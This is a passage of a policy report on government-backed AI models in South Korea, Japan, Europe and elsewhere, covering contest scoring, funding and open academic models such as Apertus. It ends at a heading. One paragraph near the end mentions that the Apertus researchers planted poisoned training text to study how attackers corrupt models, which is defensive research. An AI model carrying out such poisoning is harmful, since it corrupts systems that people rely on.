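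The best remaining argument for the models is that they help the region train and keep skilled people. Aaraj says TII wants to keep knowledge and intellectual property in the country, and MBZUAI trains graduates who might otherwise study abroad. Fatima Abu Salem, a computer scientist at the American University of Beirut, told DW that the region still relies on expatriate expertise and foreign institutions. The Atlantic Council finds that the UAE does not yet have a top-tier pool of AI engineers, although its salaries compete with Silicon Valley's.

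Departures from the Falcon team support the sceptics. Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, founded the start-up Adaptive ML that year. Guilherme Penedo, who had worked on Falcon's web data, went to Hugging Face and built widely used datasets there. TII recruited others and kept releasing models, but none was as large as Falcon-180B.

Limited outside use is another warning sign, as none of the leading base models in CNAS's count of sovereign projects comes from the Gulf. Even the Gulf's own state companies turn to American suppliers for their most ambitious work. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's oil company, already has a system built around a 70-billion-parameter language model and more than 50 years of its own data. On 2 November, it nevertheless agreed to use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej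 po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) reports similar agreements with the emirate's government and its sovereign investors, and says that funds in the region are discussing a share in OpenAI's next financing round.

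## Government-backed companies in South Korea, Japan and Europe

Few governments outside the Gulf own an AI developer. Most back private companies, which keep their shareholders, their other customers and usually the rights to the model. A state can lend these companies chips, provide data, give grants, buy shares or order finished products. The companies contribute their own engineers and capital, so taxpayers fund only part of the model. But the government gives up some control, because the company sets its own priorities once the support ends and a foreign rival may buy it.

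### The South Korean contest

South Korea has run the most elaborate scheme of this kind. Its science ministry launched a contest for a national foundation model in June 2025 (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry picked five consortia, led by the internet company Naver's cloud arm, the games company NC's AI arm, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. It gives the teams chips and data, evaluates their models at each stage and drops the weakest. Two finalists will receive support until the end of 2027, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). Their models should reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the best foreign models released in the previous six months. In August 2026, that would have meant about 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Opus 5 had 63.

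According to CNAS, SK Telecom procured its own chips for A.X K1 and drew on government grants. The ministry increased its support as the contest went on. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that the ministry provided about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second half. Each of the three remaining teams gets that many, and an official estimated that renting the chips for six months would cost roughly 40 billion won ($30 million) per team.

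The public can benefit from a team's work even if the team later drops out. SK Telecom, for example, published A.X K1's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may use, change and redistribute them, including commercially.

### The dispute over borrowed parts

The contest's basic rule is that every team must train its model from scratch. Around New Year 2026, shortly before the first evaluation, the head of another Korean start-up accused Upstage of building its model on one from the Chinese company Z.ai. His evidence was that the layers that only rescale signals were very similar in the two models, but such layers look alike even in unrelated models. Upstage publicly showed its training records and saved weights, and he apologised.

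Naver could not clear itself this way. It acknowledged that its model's vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers the language part can process, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that the ministry dropped Naver for fine-tuning overseas models instead of training its own. The ministry also eliminated NC AI and did not disclose that company's scores.

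Naver's penalty is hard to justify on security grounds, because Alibaba cannot recall weights that Naver already holds. SK Telecom had used other developers' models to write some of its training text, and the ministry let it advance. The rule makes more sense as a way to build skills, because a team that borrows a component doesn't learn how to make it. But the contest lost one of the country's strongest developers over one part of one model.

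The ministry had meant to keep four teams, so it opened an extra selection for the empty place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, another internet company that had missed the original five, all declined. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) quotes an industry insider who said many companies saw limited returns for the risk. A start-up official told the newspaper that forming and running a large consortium was a heavy burden in itself. Motif Technologies took the place, and critics complained that the ministry had changed its rules halfway through.

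### How the best-scoring team lost

In August, the ministry evaluated the four teams again and eliminated Motif. It first withheld the detailed marks, then released them after Motif asked and the other teams agreed. *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 2차 평가 SKT 1위…업스테이지·LG 뒤이어* (송) lists the marks.

| Team | Artificial Analysis index (25) | Korean state tests (15) | Outside experts (35) | Start-up heads (15) | Public (10) | Total (100) |
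|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

The state tests covered seven areas, including mathematics, safety and Korean. Ten experts from industry, universities and research institutes judged each team's technology, results and likely benefit to the economy, and checked that the model met a minimum standard of originality. 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* that the ministry gave more weight to originality and practical use after the first round. The start-up heads numbered 49, and the members of the public numbered 185.

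Motif objected that the marking had cut its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry appears to have treated the index as a mark out of 100 and awarded a quarter of it, which turns 47 into 11.9. No model in the world had scored above 63 at the time, so more than a third of the points were out of reach and the contestants ended up close together.

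Another reasonable way of converting the scores into points would have changed the result. If the ministry had given the best contestant the full 25 points and the others a proportionate share, Motif would have had about 79 points in total and LG, with about 78, would have been eliminated. Scaling the scores to Claude Opus 5's 63 would still have left Motif last. The ministry defends its criteria by saying it agreed them with the companies and announced them publicly. That answers the charge of unfairness, but the result is still sensitive to an arbitrary choice.

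Motif also did badly with the people who tried the models. One possible reason is that it had trained its model towards the index. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to look into such claims, and *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) reports that it found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. Another possibility is that testers favoured familiar names, and Motif asked whether they had known whose model they were using. On 11 September, the ministry rejected the objection and said it would explain its reasons later.

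The ministry presented the round as progress towards the frontier. *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* repeats the ministry's figures, which put the best Korean model 19 points behind the world's best in January and 16 points behind in August. The August figure depends on Motif, which the ministry had just eliminated. Upstage's Solar Open 2, the best entry still in the contest, was 26 points behind. Artificial Analysis also changed its index between the two dates, so comparing the January gap with either August gap shows little about the trend.

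### A second, larger project

By then the ministry was doubting the contest's format. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, dates the doubts to April, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview. He told 이 (2026), in *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*, that companies and experts the ministry consulted until mid-June agreed that competition had moved to a different level. Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) puts spending on the contest at about 200 billion won ($150 million) when the review became public. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, criticised the ministry's explanation, writing that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

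The government now wants to invest about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate frontier project, more than 20 times what it had spent on the contest, and to match it with private money. It would take shares instead of giving a grant. Ryu calls parity with the richest American companies unrealistic and aims for a model close to China's best open ones. In *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, 안 (2026) reports him saying that companies and experts agreed on the need to concentrate resources.

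Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that the contest supports each team with about 1,000 chips and produces models with 300 billion to 1 trillion weights. The frontier project would use more than 10,000 chips and aim for 2 trillion to 10 trillion weights. At the pace per chip planned for A.X K2's final run, 10,000 B200 chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 70 days, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for training Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Grok 4 used about 15 times as many.

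More chips would still shorten the lag. If the frontier's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, giving a programme ten times as much compute would cut its lag by about ten months. This assumes that the team could use the extra chips as efficiently as its existing ones, and SK Telecom's trouble with its first large cluster suggests that learning to do so would take time. Bae himself told lawmakers that resources alone do not produce a model like Mythos.

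The ministry first planned to give the frontier work to the contest's two finalists. According to *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"* (이, 2026), Bae said the ministry chose an open call because moving two companies from 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism. But Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, said that 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors would create a company with capital of 16 trillion won ($12 billion), and asked whether one group would get a monopoly.

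The ministry planned to open the call in December, as soon as parliament approved the budget, and to choose a recipient as early as February 2027, when the contest's final evaluation ends. In October, Ryu said that the finalists would not join automatically and that the ministry was considering whether to give them priority. But a report about LG in the following weeks said that they would get the first offer.

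The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) reports that parliament passed the budget on 2 December, including 9.4 trillion won for the science ministry to spend on "AI transformation". The government intended to pay for the frontier project from a new fund for long-term strategic investment, but the law creating that fund was still a draft in October. Whether the project can start on time therefore depends on the fund as well as the ministry's budget.

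South Korea also supports AI companies outside the contest. A state-private investment fund of 150 trillion won had provided more than 8 trillion won ($6 billion) in investment and other finance to AI-related firms by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Public Growth Fund to invest over $7.55 bil. in key AI-related sectors* (2026). It plans to provide over 10 trillion won more in 2027. The contest gets a great deal of attention, but the three teams' chips for the current round are worth only about 120 billion won.

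### Japan

Japan began by spreading its support more widely. Under a scheme called GENIAC, which started in 2024, the industry ministry helps companies and research groups pay for the computing power to train models. The first round supported about ten projects. Applicants can propose anything from a general language model to a system for self-driving cars, and the ministry does not choose a national champion.

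GENIAC is also less strict than the Korean contest about where a model comes from. Rakuten's AI 3.0, which GENIAC partly funded, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. South Korea excluded Naver for borrowing much less. The Japanese approach makes sense if the aim is to get useful models into companies quickly. It also gives officials less reason to check claims of national origin.

The newer National Foundation Model Initiative concentrates support on one effort. Features and Targets lists SoftBank, Sony and Honda among its backers. It describes the initiative as a possible pattern for other middle powers, in which a state-backed laboratory gets direct support from domestic firms that don't want to rely on American suppliers. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned to contribute about 1 trillion yen (more than $6 billion) over five years, with a model of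 about a trillion weights as an early target. That is more than the South Korean state intends to put into its frontier project.

So far this is mostly a plan. The companies involved could also be its first customers. Honda makes cars and robots, Sony makes cameras and consoles, and a model that works well in their products would have a market whatever its rank on a general index. But firms that compete for engineers and sell to each other's rivals may struggle to agree on what to build first. In CNAS's index, Japan and the UAE account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed sovereign AI investment, though CNAS warns that these totals mix announced plans with money that governments have already spent.

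### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, in Paris in 2023. It did not come out of a government programme, and private investors supplied most of its capital. France's state investment bank holds a small stake, French public bodies buy its products, and French ministers promote it abroad. After a funding round in September 2025, its largest shareholder was ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. American venture capital firms and Nvidia also own shares.

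Because of how it is financed, Mistral has to sell its products. Its Large 4 model, released in October 2026 with about 1.05 trillion weights, scored about three times as high on knowledge work as on science in the Artificial Analysis index. Mistral's customers mostly want help with documents and office work, which may explain why the model did best at knowledge work. Running it would be a burden for a small public body, because at one byte per weight it needs at least eight H200 chips just to hold the weights. Those would cost about $440,000 a year at AWS's Seoul price.

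France gets more from Mistral than the model's low overall score suggests. Poland's PLLuM and other foreign projects build on Mistral's weights, and would otherwise probably have used American or Chinese ones. But the French government has limited power to make Mistral keep publishing weights if the company's investors decide that closed models are more profitable.

Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg, Germany, built its own language models and presented itself as a European alternative to OpenAI. In 2023, it announced more than $500 million from a group of mostly German companies that included Bosch, SAP and the retailer Schwarz. By 2024, it had largely stopped competing on general models and was selling software that helped companies and public authorities use AI, including other developers' models. The Canadian developer Cohere bought it in 2026.

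Features and Targets describes the purchase as part of a consolidation among developers that struggle to compete with the leading American firms. German politicians had praised Aleph Alpha for years, but it lacked enough customers willing to pay for a German model when better foreign ones were available. A government does little to help a company by calling it a champion while buying its own AI elsewhere.

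The takeover could have been worse for Germany, because German customers still have a supplier outside the United States and China, and Canada is a middle power with the same worries about American dominance. The combined company can also spread training costs over a larger market. But a company based in Toronto now makes the decisions about the next model, and the German government must negotiate for things it could previously have expected from a domestic firm, such as German-language data or staff with security clearance.

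### Britain and India

Britain considered building its own model and decided against it. A participant in that decision now worries, in Features and Targets, that advice against building one could age badly, and compares it with the World Bank's advice to South Korea in 1969. The Bank thought a country without iron ore had no comparative advantage in steel, and the American export bank refused a loan for a planned steelworks. South Korea built it anyway. By 1985 its owner, POSCO, was producing steel more cheaply than Nippon Steel, and in 1991 the World Bank acknowledged that South Korea had changed its comparative advantage.

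The comparison supports trying to build skills that a country lacks, but it is a weaker argument for a national model. Steel keeps its value when a competitor opens a better mill, so POSCO could sell what it made while it caught up over many years, whereas a model loses customers as soon as a better one is available at a similar price. POSCO is also one success picked with hindsight, and many state-backed industries of that period failed. The author accepts part of this, since he proposes a laboratory that would extend the open-weight frontier rather than race American companies.

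British policy now favours investing in companies. In April 2026 the government launched the £500 million (about $670 million) Sovereign AI Fund, which is roughly a fifth of what South Korea plans to invest in its frontier project alone. Britain also offers time on public supercomputers. Cosine, a London start-up that makes AI coding agents, plans to train a model on Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. That is about three and a half times as many as SK Telecom used for A.X K1, but researchers across the country share the machine.

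Cosine has a narrower task than the Korean teams, and customers can easily tell whether a coding model works. The government risks little beyond computer time, and success would give Britain a useful product but not a general-purpose model to fall back on.

The small offline models that ZenteiQ released in India in November 2026 are a more radical departure. Under the Korean marking scheme, they would score poorly on the index and on the scale of their developer's ambitions. But they may be the better purchase for a border post with no reliable network, where a trillion-weight model is useless however well it scores.

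### What each kind of support rewards

LG came last on the contest's benchmarks in August, and a few months later it offered free access to K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version of its model. 이 (2026) reports in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that the model's combined result on 24 measures had risen by more than 70 percent in eight weeks. Its score on a test of office automation rose from 16.9 to 74.6.

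The new version supports two languages, down from ten, and LG published no Korean-language results. LG measured all the scores itself and made its closest comparison with DeepSeek's lighter model rather than DeepSeek's best. This doesn't prove that LG trained for the tests at the expense of general quality, but it is what one would expect from a company that had just learned where its scores fell short.

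Contests also spread money thinly while they last. Three teams with 1,000 chips each train separate models, whereas one team with all 3,000 chips would shorten its lag by about five months at the same 14-fold growth rate. But the ministry learned things from the competition that it could not have known in 2025. For example, few people would have picked Motif as the developer of the highest-scoring Korean model. The ministry then removed Motif from the programme and told it to apply for other support like any other applicant. The contest would be more useful to the ministry if strong losers could supply staff, data or methods to the winners.

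Subsidies such as GENIAC reward good grant applications. They suit a country that doesn't know which companies or uses will matter, and they can keep dozens of teams employed. But a grant for chips pays for training whether or not anyone wants the model afterwards, so a government that divides a modest budget among many applicants can end up with many models, most of which have no customers.

A ministry that signs a contract for a working translation service finds out within months whether the model is good enough, and the developer earns money that doesn't depend on its next funding round. Aleph Alpha needed more customers of this kind. But a buyer interested only in the service has no reason to prefer a national model and may choose a foreign one. Small contracts also cannot pay for a large training run before the product exists, so contracts work best once a grant or an investor has paid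 for a usable model.

Unlike grants and contracts, buying shares gives the state some influence over the company. It also ties public money to the company's commercial success, and a government that owns part of one developer may be tempted to favour it over better competitors. A minority stake may not stop a sale to a foreign buyer unless its terms include a veto. Governments can limit the damage of a takeover by requiring companies to publish the weights of publicly funded models under a permissive licence, as SK Telecom did with A.X K1. After a sale, the country would still have the latest published model, but not the engineers who could build the next one. In October, South Korea had not yet decided what share of its own frontier project the public should hold or whether to admit foreign investors.

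## University and public-consortium models

Between March and July 2022, a network of more than 1,000 researchers trained the language model BLOOM on a public supercomputer near Paris. Hugging Face coordinated the network, and French public bodies granted the computing time, worth about €3 million. BLOOM had 176 billion weights and covered 46 languages. Its training took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier.

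The researchers trained BLOOM on only about two tokens per parameter. A few weeks into the run, DeepMind published experiments indicating that about 20 tokens per parameter would have made much better use of the same compute. The researchers had only one grant of computing time, so they could not start again with a smaller model, as a company could have. The research network never trained a successor of that size, and some of its members continued this work elsewhere. Teven Le Scao, the first author of the BLOOM paper, joined Mistral. Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow helped to build Falcon-180B, which Abu Dhabi released fourteen months after BLOOM and which was trained with ten times as much compute.

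### Apertus and its training text

Switzerland's Apertus took about 17 times as much compute as BLOOM. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe the whole process, including what went wrong, in *Apertus*.

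The Swiss team's most distinctive choice was to apply websites' opt-outs from AI crawling retroactively. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version in place on the day of the crawl, so a site that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 may still have its older pages in the training data. The Swiss team collected the January 2025 files from the roughly two million web domains that supplied the most text. If a site had blocked AI crawlers by then, the team deleted its pages from the entire 2013–2024 collection. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the non-English tokens.

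The rule is an opt-out, so text stays in if its owner never published such a file or has since taken the site offline. The training data could therefore include copyrighted articles from a small newspaper whose staff have never heard of AI crawlers. The team was stricter with code and used only permissively licensed programs. It also replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, and in nine languages it dropped the 5 percent of documents that a classifier rated most toxic.

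The Apertus team used a method called the Goldfish objective to keep the model from reproducing its training text word for word. Ordinary training corrects the model's prediction of every token. The team's training skipped about 2 percent of tokens, so the model never learned the exact wording of a whole passage. To test the method, the researchers planted extracts from out-of-copyright books in the training text, repeating some of them 128 times. When they later gave Apertus the beginning of an extract, its continuation resembled the original no more than it did for books that were not in the training text.

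### What many languages bought

Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of its tokens were not English. Many of these languages had very little text, because the team kept most of them in the proportions found on the web. Later training on worked examples covered 149 languages, and the tests covered 94.

The larger Apertus model translates both to and from Romansh, one of Switzerland's four official languages, better than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but it reads Romansh much better than it writes it. On BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one, Apertus scored 37.3 from the Sursilvan variety of Romansh into German, against 28.0 for Llama. From German into Sursilvan, it scored 15.2, against 11.9.

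The team also wrote its own test of knowledge about Switzerland in English and the four national languages. The larger Apertus scored 67 percent, compared with 74 percent for Llama 3.3, an American model, and 70 percent for Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese model from Alibaba. For accurate answers about its country, a government may gain more from a stronger general model than from a larger share of local text in the training data.

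### The run on Alps

The larger Apertus model trained on 2,048 to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips in CSCS's Alps supercomputer. Training on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 million chip-hours, not counting breakdowns and slow starts. That many hours would cost $32 million to $41 million at autumn 2026 rental prices for H200 chips, but the consortium paid no rent because CSCS granted it the time.

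Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate the training compute at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times what SK Telecom used for A.X K1. That works out at about 310 trillion operations per second on each chip, almost the same speed as SK Telecom reached on similar hardware after its repairs. The Swiss engineers also had to fix faults, including one in Nvidia's driver software and a bug in the Linux operating system that crashed machines. A public supercomputing centre can evidently run a job of this size about as efficiently as a telecoms company on a rented cluster.

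The researchers could run fewer experiments. The 70-billion-weight model was only modestly better than the 8-billion one, and it barely improved in the final phase of training, when models usually improve a lot. Their main explanation is that the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights, was too low. They did not have time to test other values at full scale. They also left out the mixture-of-experts design, which keeps the number of active parameters low, because they had not tested it enough.

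Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, used about 74 times as much compute. If the frontier's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, that gap equals about 20 months of growth. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds products on Apertus, estimates that it launched around two years behind the best American models, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The two figures are close, which suggests that compute explains most of the lag. The Apertus team had also not yet used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which had helped its rivals at mathematics and coding.

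### Swiss values and a Chinese judge

For controversial topics, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter with eleven principles, such as preventing harm and keeping humans in control. It surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97 percent of those who took a side on a principle agreed with it. Few people would object to "preventing harm", so the survey gives little evidence of how Swiss people want a chatbot to handle a real dispute.

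To train Apertus on the charter, the researchers used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to grade thousands of answers from 1 to 9 on how well they fitted it. Apertus's weights, code and data are Swiss or openly available, but its behaviour now depends partly on a Chinese model's scores for which answers best fit Swiss values. Because the team published its methods, anyone can repeat this step with a different model as the grader.

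### Version 1.5

Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, reports in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that the team continued training the old models, on 2 trillion more tokens for the large one and 4 trillion for the small one. The new version accepts images and, experimentally, speech. It can also reason before it answers, but the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* warns that it can't call software tools in this mode, which limits its use as an agent.

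On 7 August, Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested the new version of Apertus for a tool that answers residents' questions about the city, comparing it with the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Liip's Josef Kruckenberg told Swissinfo that Apertus now follows instructions better and more often declines to answer when it lacks information. It still trails on Liip's most important criterion, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip has not yet used Apertus for a client.

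Oleg Lavrovsky, the Apertus project's community lead, knows of at least 70 outside deployments of the model and more than 100 adapted versions. Singapore's SEA-LION project built one of its models on Apertus, and a Basel news outlet runs a copy on its own machines to search cantonal parliament transcripts. The four million downloads in the first year are weaker evidence of use, since one automated system can download a model many times.

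Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said at the release that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models", according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The next full version is due in 2027.

### The translation tool in Ticino

Officials in the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino translate between Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. They are allowed to use online services such as DeepL, but must first remove personal details from confidential documents by hand. The canton's computing centre therefore had the company Artificialy build a translation tool that runs on the centre's own machines. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, Artificialy trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus on increasingly selective language data, and finally on human translations and feedback. The canton planned to test the tool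 first with about 100 employees.

The claim that it beats Llama Scout, which CNAS repeats, comes from Artificialy's own benchmark.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B before fine-tuning | 90 percent |
| Llama Scout | 91.4 percent |
| Apertus 70B | 92 percent |
| Apertus 8B after fine-tuning | 94 percent |

EPFL's account doesn't describe the texts, the scoring method or the number of examples. If the test had 500 sentences, a score of 92 percent would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, nearly as large as the tool's lead over Scout. The account doesn't suggest that anyone fine-tuned Scout for translation, so the benchmark probably compares a specialised model with a general one. The small Apertus was behind before it was fine-tuned.

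The result is still useful to the canton, because Scout, with 109 billion weights, needs nearly 14 times as much memory as the model that matched or beat it. But the test doesn't show that Ticino needed a Swiss model. Artificialy's earlier version of the tool, which used Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral, could have kept documents just as confidential.

Rudi Belotti, who is responsible for the canton's systems, gave openness and ethics as another important reason for the switch. He believes that Apertus was trained only on copyright-free data released for AI training. The opt-out rule does not guarantee that much, but the canton can at least look up which rule was applied to the training data, which it could not do with Mixtral.

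### Other European projects

OpenEuroLLM, the European Union's largest academic language-model project, began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and supercomputing centres, led from Charles University in Prague. Its budget is €37.4 million (roughly $43 million) over three years, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. An equal split of the full budget would give each partner about €620,000 a year, enough for perhaps six to eight researchers.

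Most of OpenEuroLLM's funding pays staff. The partners must apply separately for computing time on the EU's shared supercomputers. The project's early releases were small reference models, each trained mainly on a single language. It planned to release its first full models by mid-2026, most of a year after Apertus came out, and the final ones by 2028.

EuroLLM is smaller and was developed faster. Universities in Lisbon, Edinburgh and Paris worked with the Portuguese translation company Unbabel and trained the models on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona. The models cover 35 languages, including all 24 official languages of the EU. The largest has 22 billion weights. In the Swiss team's tests, a preview version of it nearly matched the 70-billion-weight Apertus overall and beat it on competition mathematics. The Swiss team, which is not part of the EuroLLM consortium, also used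 EuroLLM's synthetic instruction data in the last stage of its own pre-training.

The Dutch project GPT-NL has a stricter rule on training data than Apertus. The research organisation TNO, the university computing cooperative SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute received €13.5 million to train a model only on text they have a right to use. Under this opt-in rule, the project has to find and persuade the owners of text one by one. Dutch news publishers agreed to supply articles in return for a share of the licence income, which gives them a reason to want the model to succeed. Such agreements would be very hard to repeat for the 1,811 languages in Apertus's training data.

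Germany's project is SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models). The economy ministry gave research institutes and start-ups about €20 million to train a model with roughly 100 billion weights. They rent about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Deutsche Telekom's Munich data centre, so they don't have to queue for a public supercomputer. But at the November market rate of $9.52 per chip per hour, the whole grant would pay for about 100 days on those chips, leaving nothing for staff or a failed run.

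An earlier German consortium produced Teuken, a 7-billion-parameter model for all 24 official EU languages. It scored near the bottom in the Swiss team's tests.

### OLMo and Marin

The strongest fully open models in those tests came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Ai2 publishes the data, code and saved intermediate weights of its OLMo models. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation promised $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to support its open models over five years, or about $30 million a year. Ai2 released OLMo 3 that November, with up to 32 billion weights. The American government helps pay for fully open models too, even though frontier models are already developed in the United States.

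Researchers at Marin, a Stanford project, post each experiment online before they run it, along with the result they expect, and anyone can see the outcome, including failures. Google supplies much of the computing through a programme that lends its chips to academics. Marin's 2025 models had 8 billion and 32 billion weights.

The table shows these models' average scores, in percent, when the Swiss team tested them in the same set-up. The tests date from 2025, so newer versions are missing. Llama 3.3, an ordinary open-weight model from 2024, is included for comparison.

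| Model | Knowledge and common sense | Coding and mathematics | Reasoning and following instructions | Cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 63 | 54 | 62 | 62 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 68 | 57 | 75 | 58 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | 58 | 53 | 59 | 57 |
| Apertus 8B | 59 | 44 | 56 | 59 |
| Marin 8B | 55 | 52 | 56 | 53 |
| Teuken 7B | 49 | 28 | 36 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68 | 74 | 84 | 70 |

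OLMo 2 beat the larger Apertus in three of the four columns with fewer than half as many weights. Its developers concentrated on English and had a permanent staff building their second generation of models. Apertus led the fully open models on cultural knowledge, where its many languages should help. Llama matched or beat every fully open model in all four columns.

### Why these projects trail

Public supercomputers serve climate scientists, physicists and chemists as well as AI researchers. CSCS gave the Apertus team a separate section of Alps and let its jobs run for up to 48 hours at a time, which few academic groups get. The team wrote software that saved the model before each limit and queued the next job. Apertus takes a considerable share of the public computing time available to AI researchers in Switzerland, and a larger version would take more time from other research. Lavrovsky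 acknowledges that people argue about its current share.

Applying for computing time also makes planning difficult. A company that owns its chips can run a promising experiment the same day, but a consortium has to describe its run in an application months ahead. European partners may get time on machines with different chips. LUMI in Finland uses AMD chips while MareNostrum 5 uses Nvidia's, so a team that moves between them must adapt its software. The EU's planned AI gigafactories might ease the shortage of computing time, but consortia would still have to apply for it.

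Universities also can't offer company shares, which make up a large part of staff pay at frontier developers. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the work, and their contracts end after a few years. They must also publish papers, which usually require new ideas, while building a good model takes months of cleaning data and finding faults. The Apertus team listed 20 separate publications connected with the model, on topics from new training methods to the behaviour of different languages. That is an excellent result for a university, but such research takes time away from making the best possible model.

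Having many partners slows decisions, since each needs a useful part of the work. Apertus had contributors from ten organisations, but all 17 members of its core team came from ETH Zurich and EPFL, which is probably one reason it finished quickly.

The effect of legal data limits on model performance is harder to estimate. Leslie Teo, who works on SEA-LION, told Swissinfo that fully open developers must give up some data and that their models perform worse as a result. But in 2025, Fan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Apertus, trained small models with and without text from websites that had opted out, and found almost no loss of general knowledge. Performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the text. The Swiss team also largely went without books and licensed archives, and their absence may matter more than the opt-outs.

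### What these projects supply

Anyone can rebuild Apertus's training data and search it for a particular exam question, a defamatory article or the text of a competitor's manual. Users of most open-weight models can only ask the developer whether such text was included. This access to the training data is why AI Singapore chose Apertus for part of its work, and why EPFL's researchers could use it as a base for MeditronFO, a set of tools for building fully open medical models.

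A model can be hard to understand even when its data is published. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation by the Dublin research group AIAL, covers the summary of training data that EU rules require from developers. It gave one part of the Apertus summary full marks for completeness, but gave another part only 48 out of 100 for clarity.

Few institutions could reproduce the run, which took 6 million chip-hours. The saved intermediate weights are more useful because they let an inspector check short stretches of the training, which would settle the kind of dispute that arose in the South Korean contest.

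The aims of science and government can also conflict. The Swiss researchers deliberately added a small amount of "poisoned" text to the training data to study how an attacker could corrupt a model this way. They published the text, so anyone can examine it, and the research may help everyone defend against such attacks. But a ministry buying software for confidential work would normally ask its supplier for a model trained without such text.

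Fully open models give a state little power over others, because every foreign government can download them and a stronger open-weight model is usually available for any task that doesn't require accounting for training data. The domestic benefits are more solid. An authority that must show a court or parliament what data its software was trained on has few other models to choose from, and an official with access to a team like the one behind Apertus can check a supplier's claims before signing a contract.

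The people trained on these projects matter most to the state because their skills outlast the model, but they can take those skills abroad. France paid for BLOOM's computing, and some of the people who gained experience on it went to Mistral in Paris and others to Abu Dhabi. Switzerland is more likely to keep its researchers if companies like Artificialy and the telecoms operator Swisscom, a partner in the Swiss initiative, have interesting work for them when their university contracts end.

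## What a trailing model is worth when foreign access is cut off

Most governments that pay for a trailing model do so partly to have a fallback if a foreign supplier stops serving them. In June 2026, the United States cut its allies off from two frontier models for 18 days. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

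### The suspension

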